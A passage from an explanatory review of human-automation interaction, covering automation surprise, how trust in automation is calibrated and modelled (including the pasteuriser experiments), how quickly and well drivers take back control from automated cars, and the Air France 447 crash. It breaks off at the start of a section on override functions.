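In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) used the same survey to compare two explanations. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) proposed that people who trust automation too much gradually pay less attention to it and lose track of what it is doing. Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) argued that pilots, like everyone, continually fit what they see into their current understanding of the situation, and are surprised when the mismatch becomes too large to explain away. The first explanation treats the surprise as an individual's lapse, while the second treats it as a normal result of working with complicated equipment that gives little feedback.

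De Boer and Dekker derived different predictions from the two accounts and compared them with pilots' answers about their most recent surprise.

| Question | If inattention is the cause | If misunderstanding is the cause | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the automation fall? | Considerably | Not necessarily | No change for 59%, a marked fall for 9% |
| Who noticed the problem? | An alarm or a colleague | The pilot | The pilot 89%, an alarm 7%, a colleague 5% |
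| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor situation awareness | Poor knowledge of the automation | A system malfunction in 63% of cases |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that all three results support the second account. The answers on trust are evidence against the idea that one bad experience sharply reduces trust. The answers on who noticed the problem are weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, pilots may prefer to remember catching a problem themselves. The statistical tests for these two questions show only that the answers were not spread evenly across the options, and neither account predicted an even spread.

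The evidence on causes is the weakest of the three. Pilots most often blamed a malfunction, and de Boer and Dekker count those answers as misunderstandings because certified aircraft systems rarely fail. But surprises are also rare, so a fault on one flight in 500 would be enough to account for about a fifth of them. The comparison between overtrust and lack of knowledge is also misleading. Pilots named too much trust in 38 of the 180 events (21%), but de Boer and Dekker report it as 12% because they divide by all 315 reasons given. They report lack of knowledge as 19%. If that figure is a share of events, as the 63% is, pilots blamed overtrust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

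So the survey does not rule out inattention, and the better evidence for misunderstanding comes from the studies that tested what pilots knew. The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the problem is inattention, airlines should train pilots to resist complacency and check the automation more often. If it is misunderstanding, pilots need practice with ambiguous and conflicting information, and designers need to make the automation easier to understand. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what happens when it reaches or misses that target.

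Neither remedy would suit every case. More frequent checks against the second receiver could have prevented the *Royal Majesty*'s grounding, regardless of what its officers knew about the autopilot. If the usual explanation of Strasbourg is right, the crew could have checked the number they had entered and still mistaken it for a descent angle.

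## Trust and the decision to rely on automation

Operators who understand their automation still have to decide when to use it and how closely to check it, and both decisions depend partly on trust. In *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a machine or another person will help them achieve their aims when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching the automation on, leaving it on or acting on its advice.

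People's trust in automation often doesn't match their reliance on it. A driver may trust a lane-centring system but steer by hand because the exit is a minute away and switching the system on isn't worth the effort. Another driver may doubt the same system but leave it on because they are too tired to steer well. An observer who saw only which car was steering itself would misjudge both drivers' trust. Lee and See list other influences on reliance, including workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the automation and a lack of time to do so.

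### Misuse, disuse and calibration

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished four ways of employing automation. Use is an operator's choice to switch it on or off. Misuse is relying on it when it isn't good enough, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did after the satellite signal was lost. As with complacency, a bad outcome alone does not prove misuse. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as in Lee and See's example of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who have to supervise it. Uber's decision to leave one person alone in each test car is arguably an example.

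Lee and See trace much misuse and disuse of automation to poor calibration, a mismatch between trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust leads to disuse. Trust that is well calibrated on average can still be wrong in particular conditions. For example, a lane-centring system might make a dangerous error every 100,000 kilometres on clear motorway but every 100 kilometres at roadworks. A driver whose trust is about right for the average trip will trust the system far too much at roadworks.

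Lee and See also describe this problem in terms of resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes, and this driver's resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A driver with high functional specificity can trust the speed control and doubt the steering. One with high temporal specificity becomes wary when the cones appear and relaxes after the last one.

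Calibration is easier to define than to measure. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, but a trust rating of 8 out of 10 does not correspond to any particular number of errors per kilometre. Researchers can show fairly easily that trust moves in the right direction when reliability changes. To show that trust is at the right level, they need to express trust and reliability in the same units, for example by asking drivers how many errors they expect in the next 1,000 kilometres.

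People can base their trust on what the automation has done so far, how it works, and what its designers built it for, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. A driver might trust lane centring because it has worked on 300 trips, because they know it follows painted lines, or because the manual describes it as a motorway system. People learn little about rare errors from personal experience, so process and purpose matter a good deal. A driver who knows the system follows painted lines can expect trouble where roadworks have left two sets of them, even if it has never failed there.

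### The pasteuriser experiments

Much of the early evidence on trust in automation comes from experiments with a simulated dairy. *Trust in Automation: Part II*, by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray (1996), reports experiments in which participants pumped raw milk from a vat through a heater and tried to pasteurise as much of it as possible. Milk between 70 and 85 °C flowed into the output vat, cooler milk recirculated, and hotter milk went to waste. Participants could set the pump's flow rate themselves or leave it to an automatic controller.

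Muir and Moray introduced faults in both the pump and its display. The pump delivered exactly the flow requested, or missed it by a constant or a random amount, and the display was either accurate or wrong in the same two ways. This gave nine versions of the plant, and participants rated their trust after working with each.

Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even when it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Lee and See add that a small unpredictable error reduced trust more than a large constant one. This is sensible, since an operator who knows that a pump always delivers 10% too much can compensate by setting it lower. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions but not to independent components, so trust had some functional specificity.

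Participants used the automation they trusted and preferred manual control when they distrusted it. They also watched trusted automation less. Trust may reduce monitoring, but less monitoring may also help maintain trust, because people who look less often see fewer faults. Lee and See suggest that trust can keep growing in this way even when the automation occasionally fails.

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 students in Japan. She excluded three because they had let the plant crash. The other nine rated their trust at 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and at 75 when it was randomly wrong. Errors in the pump itself had no clear overall effect on trust, but with only nine participants the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

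The Japanese students left the pump on automatic about 64% of the time, compared with 12% in Muir and Moray's original study. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become used to automation since the 1980s, but her participants also found the manual task hard and cared a lot about their scores. Muir and Moray found that trust depended at first on faith in how the pump would cope with future situations, and only later on its dependability and predictability. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Lee and See's account allows for either result, because they think the basis of trust depends on what information people have and doesn't follow a fixed sequence.

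### How trust falls and recovers

In 1992, John Lee and Moray used a similar plant to track trust from trial to trial. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the experiment. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, controlling each by hand or leaving it on automatic. They completed ten training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Pump faults began on trials 26 and 40.

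Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Lee and See report that trust recovered over several trials after a temporary fault. With a lasting fault, it declined until participants understood the problem and learned to work around it. Trust did not fully return to its earlier level, perhaps because people who have switched to manual control can no longer see how well the automatic controller is performing.

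Lee and Moray summarised these changes in a time-series model. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) restates the part that deals with performance. With faults added in the same form, the model is

$$T_t = \phi_1 T_{t-1} + A_1\,(P_t + \phi_2 P_{t-1}) + A_2\,(F_t + \phi_3 F_{t-1})$$

- $T_t$ is trust after trial $t$, and $T_{t-1}$ is trust after the trial before.
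- $P_t$ is the plant's performance on trial $t$, measured by its output of pasteurised milk.
- $F_t$ represents the fault, and is zero when there is none.
- $\phi_1$ is the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next.
- $A_1$ and $A_2$ are how strongly performance and faults affect trust. $A_2$ is negative.
- $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ adjust for the previous trial. If $\phi_3$ is negative, the second trial of a lasting fault reduces trust by less than the first.

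Because trust carries over from one trial to the next, a single fault affects it most at once and less on later trials. The ratings may fit the model partly because of how the experimenters asked for them. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling* notes that the experimenters told participants to assess the plant's predictability and dependability, which may have encouraged them to tie their ratings closely to performance.

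### Trust and self-confidence

In 1994 Lee and Moray considered operators' confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the automation. Lee and See report that participants tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and automatic control when the reverse was true. A time-series equation based on trust, self-confidence, earlier use of the automation and personal bias towards one mode accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how much people used the automation. Part of that fit comes from people continuing as before, because the equation included their earlier use.

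The following run uses invented numbers to combine the two findings. Suppose that trust carries over at 0.6, each percentage point of output adds 0.04, a fault subtracts 2, and the previous trial's output and faults have no separate effect:

$$T_t = 0.6\,T_{t-1} + 0.04\,P_t - 2F_t$$

The plant normally pasteurises 80% of the milk, but only 60% during the fault. The operator's self-confidence stays at 6.5, and the operator uses the automatic controller whenever their trust in it is above 6.5.

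| Trial | What happens | Trust afterwards | Choice for the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal output, 80% | 8.0 | Automatic |
| 2 | Pump fault, output 60% | 5.2 | Manual |
| 3 | Fault repaired, output 80% | 6.3 | Manual |
| 4 | Normal output, 80% | 7.0 | Automatic |
| 5 | Normal output, 80% | 7.4 | Automatic |

On trial 2, for example, trust is 0.6 × 8 + 0.04 × 60 − 2 = 5.2. One bad trial leads the operator to use manual control for two trials, even though the pump is working again.

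The recovery depends on the equation's assumption that the operator credits the automation with the good output on trials 3 and 4, even while running the pump by hand. An operator who counted only what they had seen the controller do would stay at 5.2 and never switch back. Lee and See describe how this kind of feedback can push people towards fully automatic or fully manual control and turn a small difference in initial trust into a large difference in use. Six of the nine participants in Jieun Lee's replication stayed with one mode, three with each. The feedback would produce this pattern, but these participants may also have had a fixed preference from the start.

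Whether operators should rely on automation depends on whether it performs better than they do, so they can choose badly by misjudging themselves as well as the machine. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and so performed exactly as well. They also cite a study of navigation aids in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city. Those drivers could use their own knowledge of the streets instead, so their response may have been reasonable.

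### What moves trust

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined correlational studies with experiments that compared groups or conditions. The standardised differences below use the same scale as the results on partial automation, where 0.5 is a medium effect.

| Influences on trust | Standardised difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.48 | .34 |
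| Features of the automation | 0.53 | .41 |
| Features of the person | 0.49 | .16 |
| Features of the environment | Too few results | Too few results |

A correlation of .41 corresponds to about 17% of the variance in trust, and one of .16 to less than 3%. The automation's characteristics therefore seem to matter more than the user's, at least in the correlational studies. The group comparisons hardly support that ranking, and their 164 effects come from only 30 studies, so they are not all independent evidence. The gap in the last row is unfortunate because time pressure and competing tasks are a large part of a supervisor's working conditions.

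Trust also depends on when failures occur, which average reliability does not show. Lee and See report that when automation starts out unreliable and then improves, people trust it less than its later performance deserves, and that trust holds up better when reliability starts high and then declines. Estimates of the reliability below which trust falls quickly range from 60% to 90%, depending on the system and the setting.

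Yang and colleagues tracked these changes in an experiment with 75 people. Participants first studied 150 pictures. On each of 40 trials, they saw a pair of pictures and tried to pick the one they had studied. They received a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid.

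Wrong recommendations lowered trust more than correct ones raised it. This can be a reasonable response to an aid that is usually right. Suppose an aid has been right nine times out of ten. Another correct answer raises its record from 90% to 91%, while a wrong one lowers it to 82%. A person whose trust simply followed that record would react about nine times as strongly to the wrong answer.

Two of the other results are harder to justify as estimates of the aid's reliability. Bad advice reduced trust more if the participant's final answer was also wrong, although the advice was equally bad when the participant ignored it. Good advice raised trust more if the participant's own first answer had been wrong. In both cases, people seem to have judged the aid partly by how much it had helped or hurt their results. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a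 model in which trust can respond unequally to good and bad performance. The model switches between several linear equations, with coefficients fitted to each supervisor, whereas Lee and Moray's model uses one equation throughout.

The kind of error may also affect trust. Li (2025), in *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, cites earlier work suggesting that false alarms and missed events affect trust through separate processes, and that false alarms may damage it more. If so, operators may be especially prone to distrust warnings of rare failures, since most of these warnings will be false even when the detector is good.

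Drivers' trust also changes with experience. Walker and colleagues (2018) asked people how much they trusted partially automated cars before they had driven any, immediately after driving two types on the road, and two weeks later. The drivers tended to overestimate the cars beforehand, and their ratings changed markedly after the drive. Kraus and colleagues (2019) studied conditional automation in *The more you know*. According to Jieun Lee, trust kept rising as the automation drove without errors, and a takeover request lowered it only briefly. Neither finding shows that people end up with the right level of trust, because a few hours of driving include hardly any of the rare errors that matter most.

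People also seem to want automation to behave differently from themselves. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people adjusted an automated car in a simulator and chose lower speeds and larger following distances than they had used when driving by hand. The experiment did not measure trust, but it suggests that owners would not necessarily trust a car that drives exactly as they do.

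Trust in particular functions is likely to be a bigger problem for users of AI agents than it was in the dairy, where each controller did one job. A user whose agent has correctly filed a hundred expense claims has little evidence about how well it negotiates a contract. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* treats calibration as a central problem for people who use such agents under time pressure and with several sources of information. It describes the danger of automation bias, in which people defer to a system's output even when they have evidence against it.

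### Describing a system's limits to drivers

A good description of a system might help people anticipate rare errors when experience is a poor guide to them. However, *A field test of how marketing and branding emphasis changes usage* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2020) reports concern that names such as "autopilot" give drivers a false impression of systems they must constantly monitor.

In a 2018 driving simulator study, Moritz Körber and colleagues tested how drivers are affected by the way an automated car is introduced to them. One group received a video, a text and a practice drive that promoted trust in the car, and another received versions that lowered it. *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance* (Souders, Agrawal and Peeta, 2022) reports that drivers in the first group watched the road less and spent more time on another task.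 When they had to take over, they made riskier manoeuvres and were more likely to crash.

The two groups received different practice as well as different descriptions. Drivers in the high-trust group practised taking over on an empty road, while those in the low-trust group practised in a critical situation that resembled the later test. The low-trust group's better driving may therefore have come more from practice than from caution.

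Souders and colleagues gave two groups the same practice and almost the same video about conditional automation. One group's video ended with a reminder to keep watching for hazards and be ready to take over, while the other's ended with the safety and convenience that more advanced cars might bring. The participants then made three motorway drives while copying numbers on a tablet. On one drive the car passed a slow vehicle too closely, on another it braked late, and on the remaining one a broken-down vehicle appeared from behind a bus and the driver had to take control.

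The ending of the video made no clear difference to how much people watched the road or how well they took over. Takeover times differed between the groups by about 0.13 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 seconds in the same direction to 0.11 seconds in the opposite direction. The only clear difference was that the group told of future benefits increasingly felt that they had known or used similar systems.

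This experiment tests the effect of wording more strictly than Körber's, but with a weaker manipulation. Both groups had already learned what the system could and could not do and knew that their pay depended partly on driving safely. Because no group lacked that information, the experiment cannot show whether the shared part of the video helped. It does suggest that a closing reminder adds little to it.

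Souders and colleagues describe an experiment in which printed information, similar to an owner's manual, did not help drivers recognise when they needed to take control. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, finds no consistent relationship in earlier research between knowing a system's limits and trusting or relying on it. She also doubts that teaching drivers a list of limitations is practical. A driver would have to remember the relevant limitation, recognise the situation on the road and act in time, and a description directly helps only with remembering.

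### Is trust the right thing to measure?

One objection to all this research is that trust is a poor predictor of what people do. In Jieun Lee's replication, trust correlated at only .31 with use of the automatic pump, accounting for about a tenth of the variance. That estimate is far less certain than one based on 324 independent observations, because it comes from nine people who each gave 36 ratings. Average use of the automatic mode stayed between 60% and 68% in all nine versions of the plant, whatever the fault.

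General attitudes can be even more misleading. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to be complacent detected 53% of automation failures, while low scorers detected 19%. They also cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject the automated aids in practice.

Lee and See's definition provides part of an answer. They hold that trust guides reliance without determining it, so the link between trust and reliance should weaken when people lack time, find the automation troublesome to engage or have little confidence in their own skill. Muir and Moray did find a strong correlation in their version of the dairy. But like the defence of the lumberjack effect, this defence can fit almost any result unless researchers specify in advance how strong the link should be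 in a given setting.

Chiou raises a different objection. She accepts Lee and See's definition but calls their way of applying it narrow. It suits tasks in which a person receives a signal from a machine and decides whether to act on it, where the aim is to match the person's expectations to the machine's capability. In her view, this approach has reached its limit for increasingly autonomous systems in open settings, where researchers also need to ask who depends on whose decisions and whether the people and the automation have compatible goals. She had already proposed a broader concept in *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023), written with the same Lee.

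Chiou also notes that researchers have dozens of ways to measure trust. One of them, a scorecard based on standards for judging the work of human intelligence analysts, correlated surprisingly well with established trust questionnaires. This may mean that the instruments measure something real, or that people who like a system rate it highly on almost any scale.

Chiou thinks the narrow and broad concepts can coexist, which seems right. A driver using lane centring still faces the narrow question of whether to believe that the car will follow the next bend. But reliance is what matters for that driver's safety, and researchers can measure it directly by recording where the driver looks and when they take the wheel. Trust ratings can then help explain why drivers behave as they do. Drivers who look away for long periods because they think the system never fails might change their behaviour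 if they had better information. Telling drivers that the system is unreliable will probably not help if they already rate it that way and still look away for just as long.

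## Taking back control in time

Whether or not a driver trusts an automated system, it may reach a situation it can't handle and leave the driver only seconds to replace it. In conditional automation, the car announces this with a takeover request, usually a sound and a message on the dashboard. In partial automation there may be no announcement, so the driver has to see the need for themselves. (Drivers also take over simply because they want to, but then they choose the moment.)

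### From the request to a steady car

A driver may be reading a phone while the car travels at 130 km/h under conditional automation. If a crashed lorry blocks the lane and the takeover request sounds seven seconds before the car would hit it, the lorry is 253 metres away. In that time the driver has to notice the sound, look up, put the phone down and return hands and feet to the controls. They also have to understand the scene, choose between braking and changing lanes, act, and steady the car.

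These steps overlap, and people don't always take them in the same order. Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023), in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, gave 30 people four requests each on public roads. After 72% of the requests, drivers looked at the instrument panel before putting their hands on the wheel, putting a foot on the accelerator and switching the automation off. The timing and order varied from person to person. A driver can easily have their hands on the wheel before knowing why the car issued the request.

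The time budget runs from the request until the automation reaches its limit, which in this example is the collision. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Experimenters often define that input as turning the steering wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10%. Takeover quality describes how well the driver then controls the car, including how hard they brake, how far they swerve and how close they come to hitting something.

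If the driver brakes steadily and stops just short of the lorry, the deceleration they need is

$$a = \frac{v}{2\,(B - T)}$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second (36.1 at 130 km/h), $B$ is the time budget and $T$ is the takeover time. Halving the time left after the first input doubles the braking required.

| Takeover time | Distance covered by then | Time left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
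| 1.5 s | 54 m | 5.5 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 90 m | 4.5 s | 4.0 m/s² |
| 4 s | 144 m | 3 s | 6.0 m/s² |
| 5 s | 181 m | 2 s | 9.0 m/s² |

Everyday braking rarely exceeds about 3 m/s², and 9 m/s² is close to the limit of good tyres on a dry road. A driver who needs five seconds to take back control therefore has two seconds left in theory, but almost no margin for error.

### A fast response can be a bad one

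The calculation assumes that the driver's first input is the right one. By takeover time alone, a driver who jerks the wheel after 1.2 seconds and swerves into an occupied lane does much better than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes smoothly after three seconds.

Drivers with less time respond sooner. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers took over in an average of 2.10 seconds when they had five seconds to do so and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. However, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) note in *It’s about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* that drivers in that experiment performed worse than people who had been driving manually. The drivers taking over left their lane, steered late, or braked and swerved with two to three times the acceleration of the manual drivers.

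The speed and quality of a takeover may also depend on different factors. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 466 simulator takeovers by 57 people, each requested seven seconds before a collision. Drivers with better situation awareness tended to respond sooner. Takeover quality was more closely related to spare capacity, the difference between how capable drivers felt and how demanding they found the task. These are statistical associations, based partly on ratings drivers gave after each takeover, and drivers may well remember a smooth takeover as easy.

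The time drivers need to complete a takeover depends heavily on the hazard. *When Context Dominates*, a simulator study by Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), found that drivers took about 15 seconds when a pedestrian appeared unexpectedly and 6.5 seconds less when the hazard was a stationary crash. A pedestrian may stop, turn back or keep walking, so the driver has to keep revising the plan after first using the controls. A conversation or a memory task made no clear difference to takeover time, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of two seconds in either direction.

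### What makes takeovers slower

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table gives the average differences between conditions of the same experiment.

| What differed | Change in takeover time | Basis |
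|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Request given, compared with none | −0.58 s | Statistically significant |
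| Second takeover, compared with first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |

Drivers take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. A driver with 20 seconds can check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the wheel. A long takeover time is therefore a bad sign only if the driver needed to act sooner, and a driver with a short budget can take over quickly but brake hard.

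The 1.33-second delay for handheld devices is uncertain. A statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the experiments puts it at 0.56 seconds, which at 130 km/h means 20 extra metres instead of 48. The direction of the effect is consistent, though, plausibly because the driver has to put the device somewhere before taking the wheel. The same model supports the effect of traffic, with a delay of 0.43 seconds when drivers had to take other road users into account. Age made no consistent difference.

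Sounds and vibrations work better than visual messages because they reach a driver who is looking elsewhere. In test-track experiments, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, found that the most effective takeover requests had a non-visual component. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, added peppermint scent to an audible request after 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving. Drivers reported smelling it in eight of 13 takeovers when the experimenter's cue to release it coincided with the sound, but in only two of eight when the cue came three seconds earlier. Technical failures left 33 usable takeovers, and nobody measured when the scent reached the driver, so the experiment can't show which timing is better. It does illustrate that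 a driver doesn't necessarily notice a warning when it is sent.

Ordinary drivers probably take over more slowly than the average of 2.72 seconds suggests. Most of the experiments tested the same people in several conditions, and drivers were one second faster on their second takeover. The averages also leave out participants who never responded. A car owner may drive for months before the first real takeover request, and may have forgotten what it sounds like.

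Averages also hide the slow responses that cause crashes. Suppose takeover times average three seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail typical of reaction times. Half of all drivers then act within 2.7 seconds, but about 2% still haven't acted after seven seconds, and about one in 370 hasn't after ten. With a million takeovers a year, drivers would take more than seven seconds to act in about 20,000 of them.

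### How much time is enough

Experiments often give drivers a time budget of seven seconds to take back control, though there is little evidence that this is enough. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. It defines the budget as the driver's expected takeover time plus a buffer for carrying out the manoeuvre. In the experiments it tabulates, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the recommended buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, so most of the budget is for the manoeuvre that follows the driver's first input.

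Those recommendations depend heavily on which time budgets the experimenters tested. In eight of the 11 experiments in the table, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Researchers who compare only four and seven seconds and recommend seven have not shown whether ten would be better.

Liang and colleagues propose that results improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and because long transitions are inefficient. They describe this curve as qualitative, and no experiment has measured its shape. However, at least one study in their review suggests that a long budget suits some drivers, since older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The review recommends adapting the budget to the driver and the road. This makes sense if the car can predict how long a driver will need,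 but an underestimate would leave a slow driver with too little time.

Regulators have had to set specific times anyway. UN Regulation 157, which sets international rules for automated lane-keeping systems that let the driver look away, calls the takeover request a transition demand. The car has to keep driving while it waits for the driver, and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows down and stops. It normally has to wait at least ten seconds after the demand began before it starts this stop, but it may start immediately after a severe failure. If the need for a takeover is predictable, such as at the end of a motorway, the car has to give the demand early enough to stop before getting there.

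Ten seconds is long compared with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, and every participant in the public-road experiment switched the automation off within that time. But the experiment had only 30 participants, too few to reveal a failure that affects one driver in several hundred, and all of them knew they were in a study.

More importantly, the regulation requires the car to begin stopping if the driver doesn't take over in time, whereas in a typical simulator test the car hits something. The car must also brake or steer if a collision is imminent. At 130 km/h, it would cover 361 metres during the ten seconds allowed for takeover. If it then braked at 4 m/s², it would need another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. A driver who does nothing ends up stationary on a motorway, possibly in a live lane, which is dangerous but much less so than hitting a lorry at full speed. Without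 this fallback, the ten-second limit would be far harder to defend.

### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis used real cars. Simulators let researchers repeat dangerous situations under identical conditions, but participants can't get hurt, so they may feel less urgency. Simulators also can't reproduce months of trouble-free use. In the experiment with 466 takeovers, the automation had been driving for only 30 to 60 seconds before each request, and every participant took over nine times.

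Results from real cars are also mixed. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that four companies reported. These cases involved test drivers, whose job was to be ready, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over. In a doctoral thesis, Pipkorn concludes from tests in realistic settings that automation impairs drivers less than earlier research suggested, but also reports that several drivers still looked mainly away from the road just after a takeover request. A driver can therefore switch the automation off in good time without yet being ready to drive.

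### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

The research discussed so far concerns how quickly drivers can return their attention to the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied drivers who were already watching it. Participants supervised a highly reliable system on a Swedish test track for half an hour. They had learned that the system had limits and that they were responsible for intervening, and they received reminders if they looked away too much.

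Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, describe what happened to the 76 drivers who then met an obstacle. They were following another car at up to 70 km/h. From the top of a rise, about 11 seconds away, they could briefly see a stationary object in their lane, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. The car ahead then hid the object until that car swerved out of the lane, leaving the drivers about three seconds to react. The automation neither braked nor gave a warning.

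Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. None of the 21 braked, about half never steered, and a third never put their hands on the wheel. Yet all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, so a camera that checked only where they were looking would have detected almost nothing wrong.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel didn't help. Nine of the 30 drivers required to do so crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 others, and the two groups in the main comparison began steering at similar times. Trust made a clearer difference. After the test, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. All 21 who crashed reported high trust, as did 25 who avoided the object, while none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. Nearly all of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

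Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers need to understand that they must act, and that looking at the hazard or holding the wheel is not enough. On this account, a driver can see an obstacle getting closer and still wait, expecting the car to brake as it usually does. By the time the driver realizes the car won't brake, they may be too close to avoid the obstacle.

But the drivers gave these answers after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle has a reason to say they thought the car would stop. Earlier attention may also have mattered. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half-hour, and as a group they also looked at it less just before the object came into view. Perhaps high trust led them both to look away and to wait. Waiting may also have seemed less dangerous on a test track, where a driver might reasonably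 hesitate to swerve for a garbage bag. However, eight of the 30 drivers who met the inflatable car hit it, so hesitation over the bag can't explain all the crashes.

Pipkorn and colleagues later repeated the situation with simulated conditional automation. Drivers were free to read or use their phones, but received a takeover request 9 or 18 seconds before they would reach the obstacle. Once they had switched the automation off, a voice told them to drive the car. All 33 avoided the obstacle, as did 15 others who steered by hand with adaptive cruise control. Drivers who received the request 18 seconds ahead started braking earlier than those who received it 9 seconds ahead, some before the obstacle came into view.

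People who had been free to ignore the road did better than those who had been watching it. The takeover request gave them time and removed any doubt about who was driving. The two experiments differed in other ways, though; for example, all the participants in the later one were Volvo employees. And even with no crashes among 33 drivers, the true crash rate could be as high as about 9%. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that time spent watching the road determines how well a person takes over.

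### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds, so the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its final report (2012).

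The pilot at the controls announced almost immediately that he was flying the aircraft. This was an excellent takeover time by the measure that driving researchers use. But he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot had switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

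Unlike the drivers on the test track, who were waiting for the automation to act, the crew knew that it had disconnected, but they did not know why or what the aircraft was doing. The cockpit displayed messages about the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but none that clearly identified the disagreement between the airspeed readings. The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected it, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and the speed reading became valid.

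The missing explanation was only one of the causes. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, and the BEA found that these pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speeds. Four minutes would have been plenty of time for a crew that had recognised the problem. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots set a known pitch angle and engine thrust, which keep the aircraft flying safely without a speed reading. But the crew had to identify the problem before they could choose that procedure.

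## How override functions work and how they fail

In an override, a person countermands automation that would otherwise have carried on. On Air France 447, by contrast, the autopilot switched itself off and left the crew in control. After an override, the automation may keep doing part of the job, so the operator needs to know which part is now theirs.

### What the machine does after an override

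| Type of override | What the person does | What the machine does next | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
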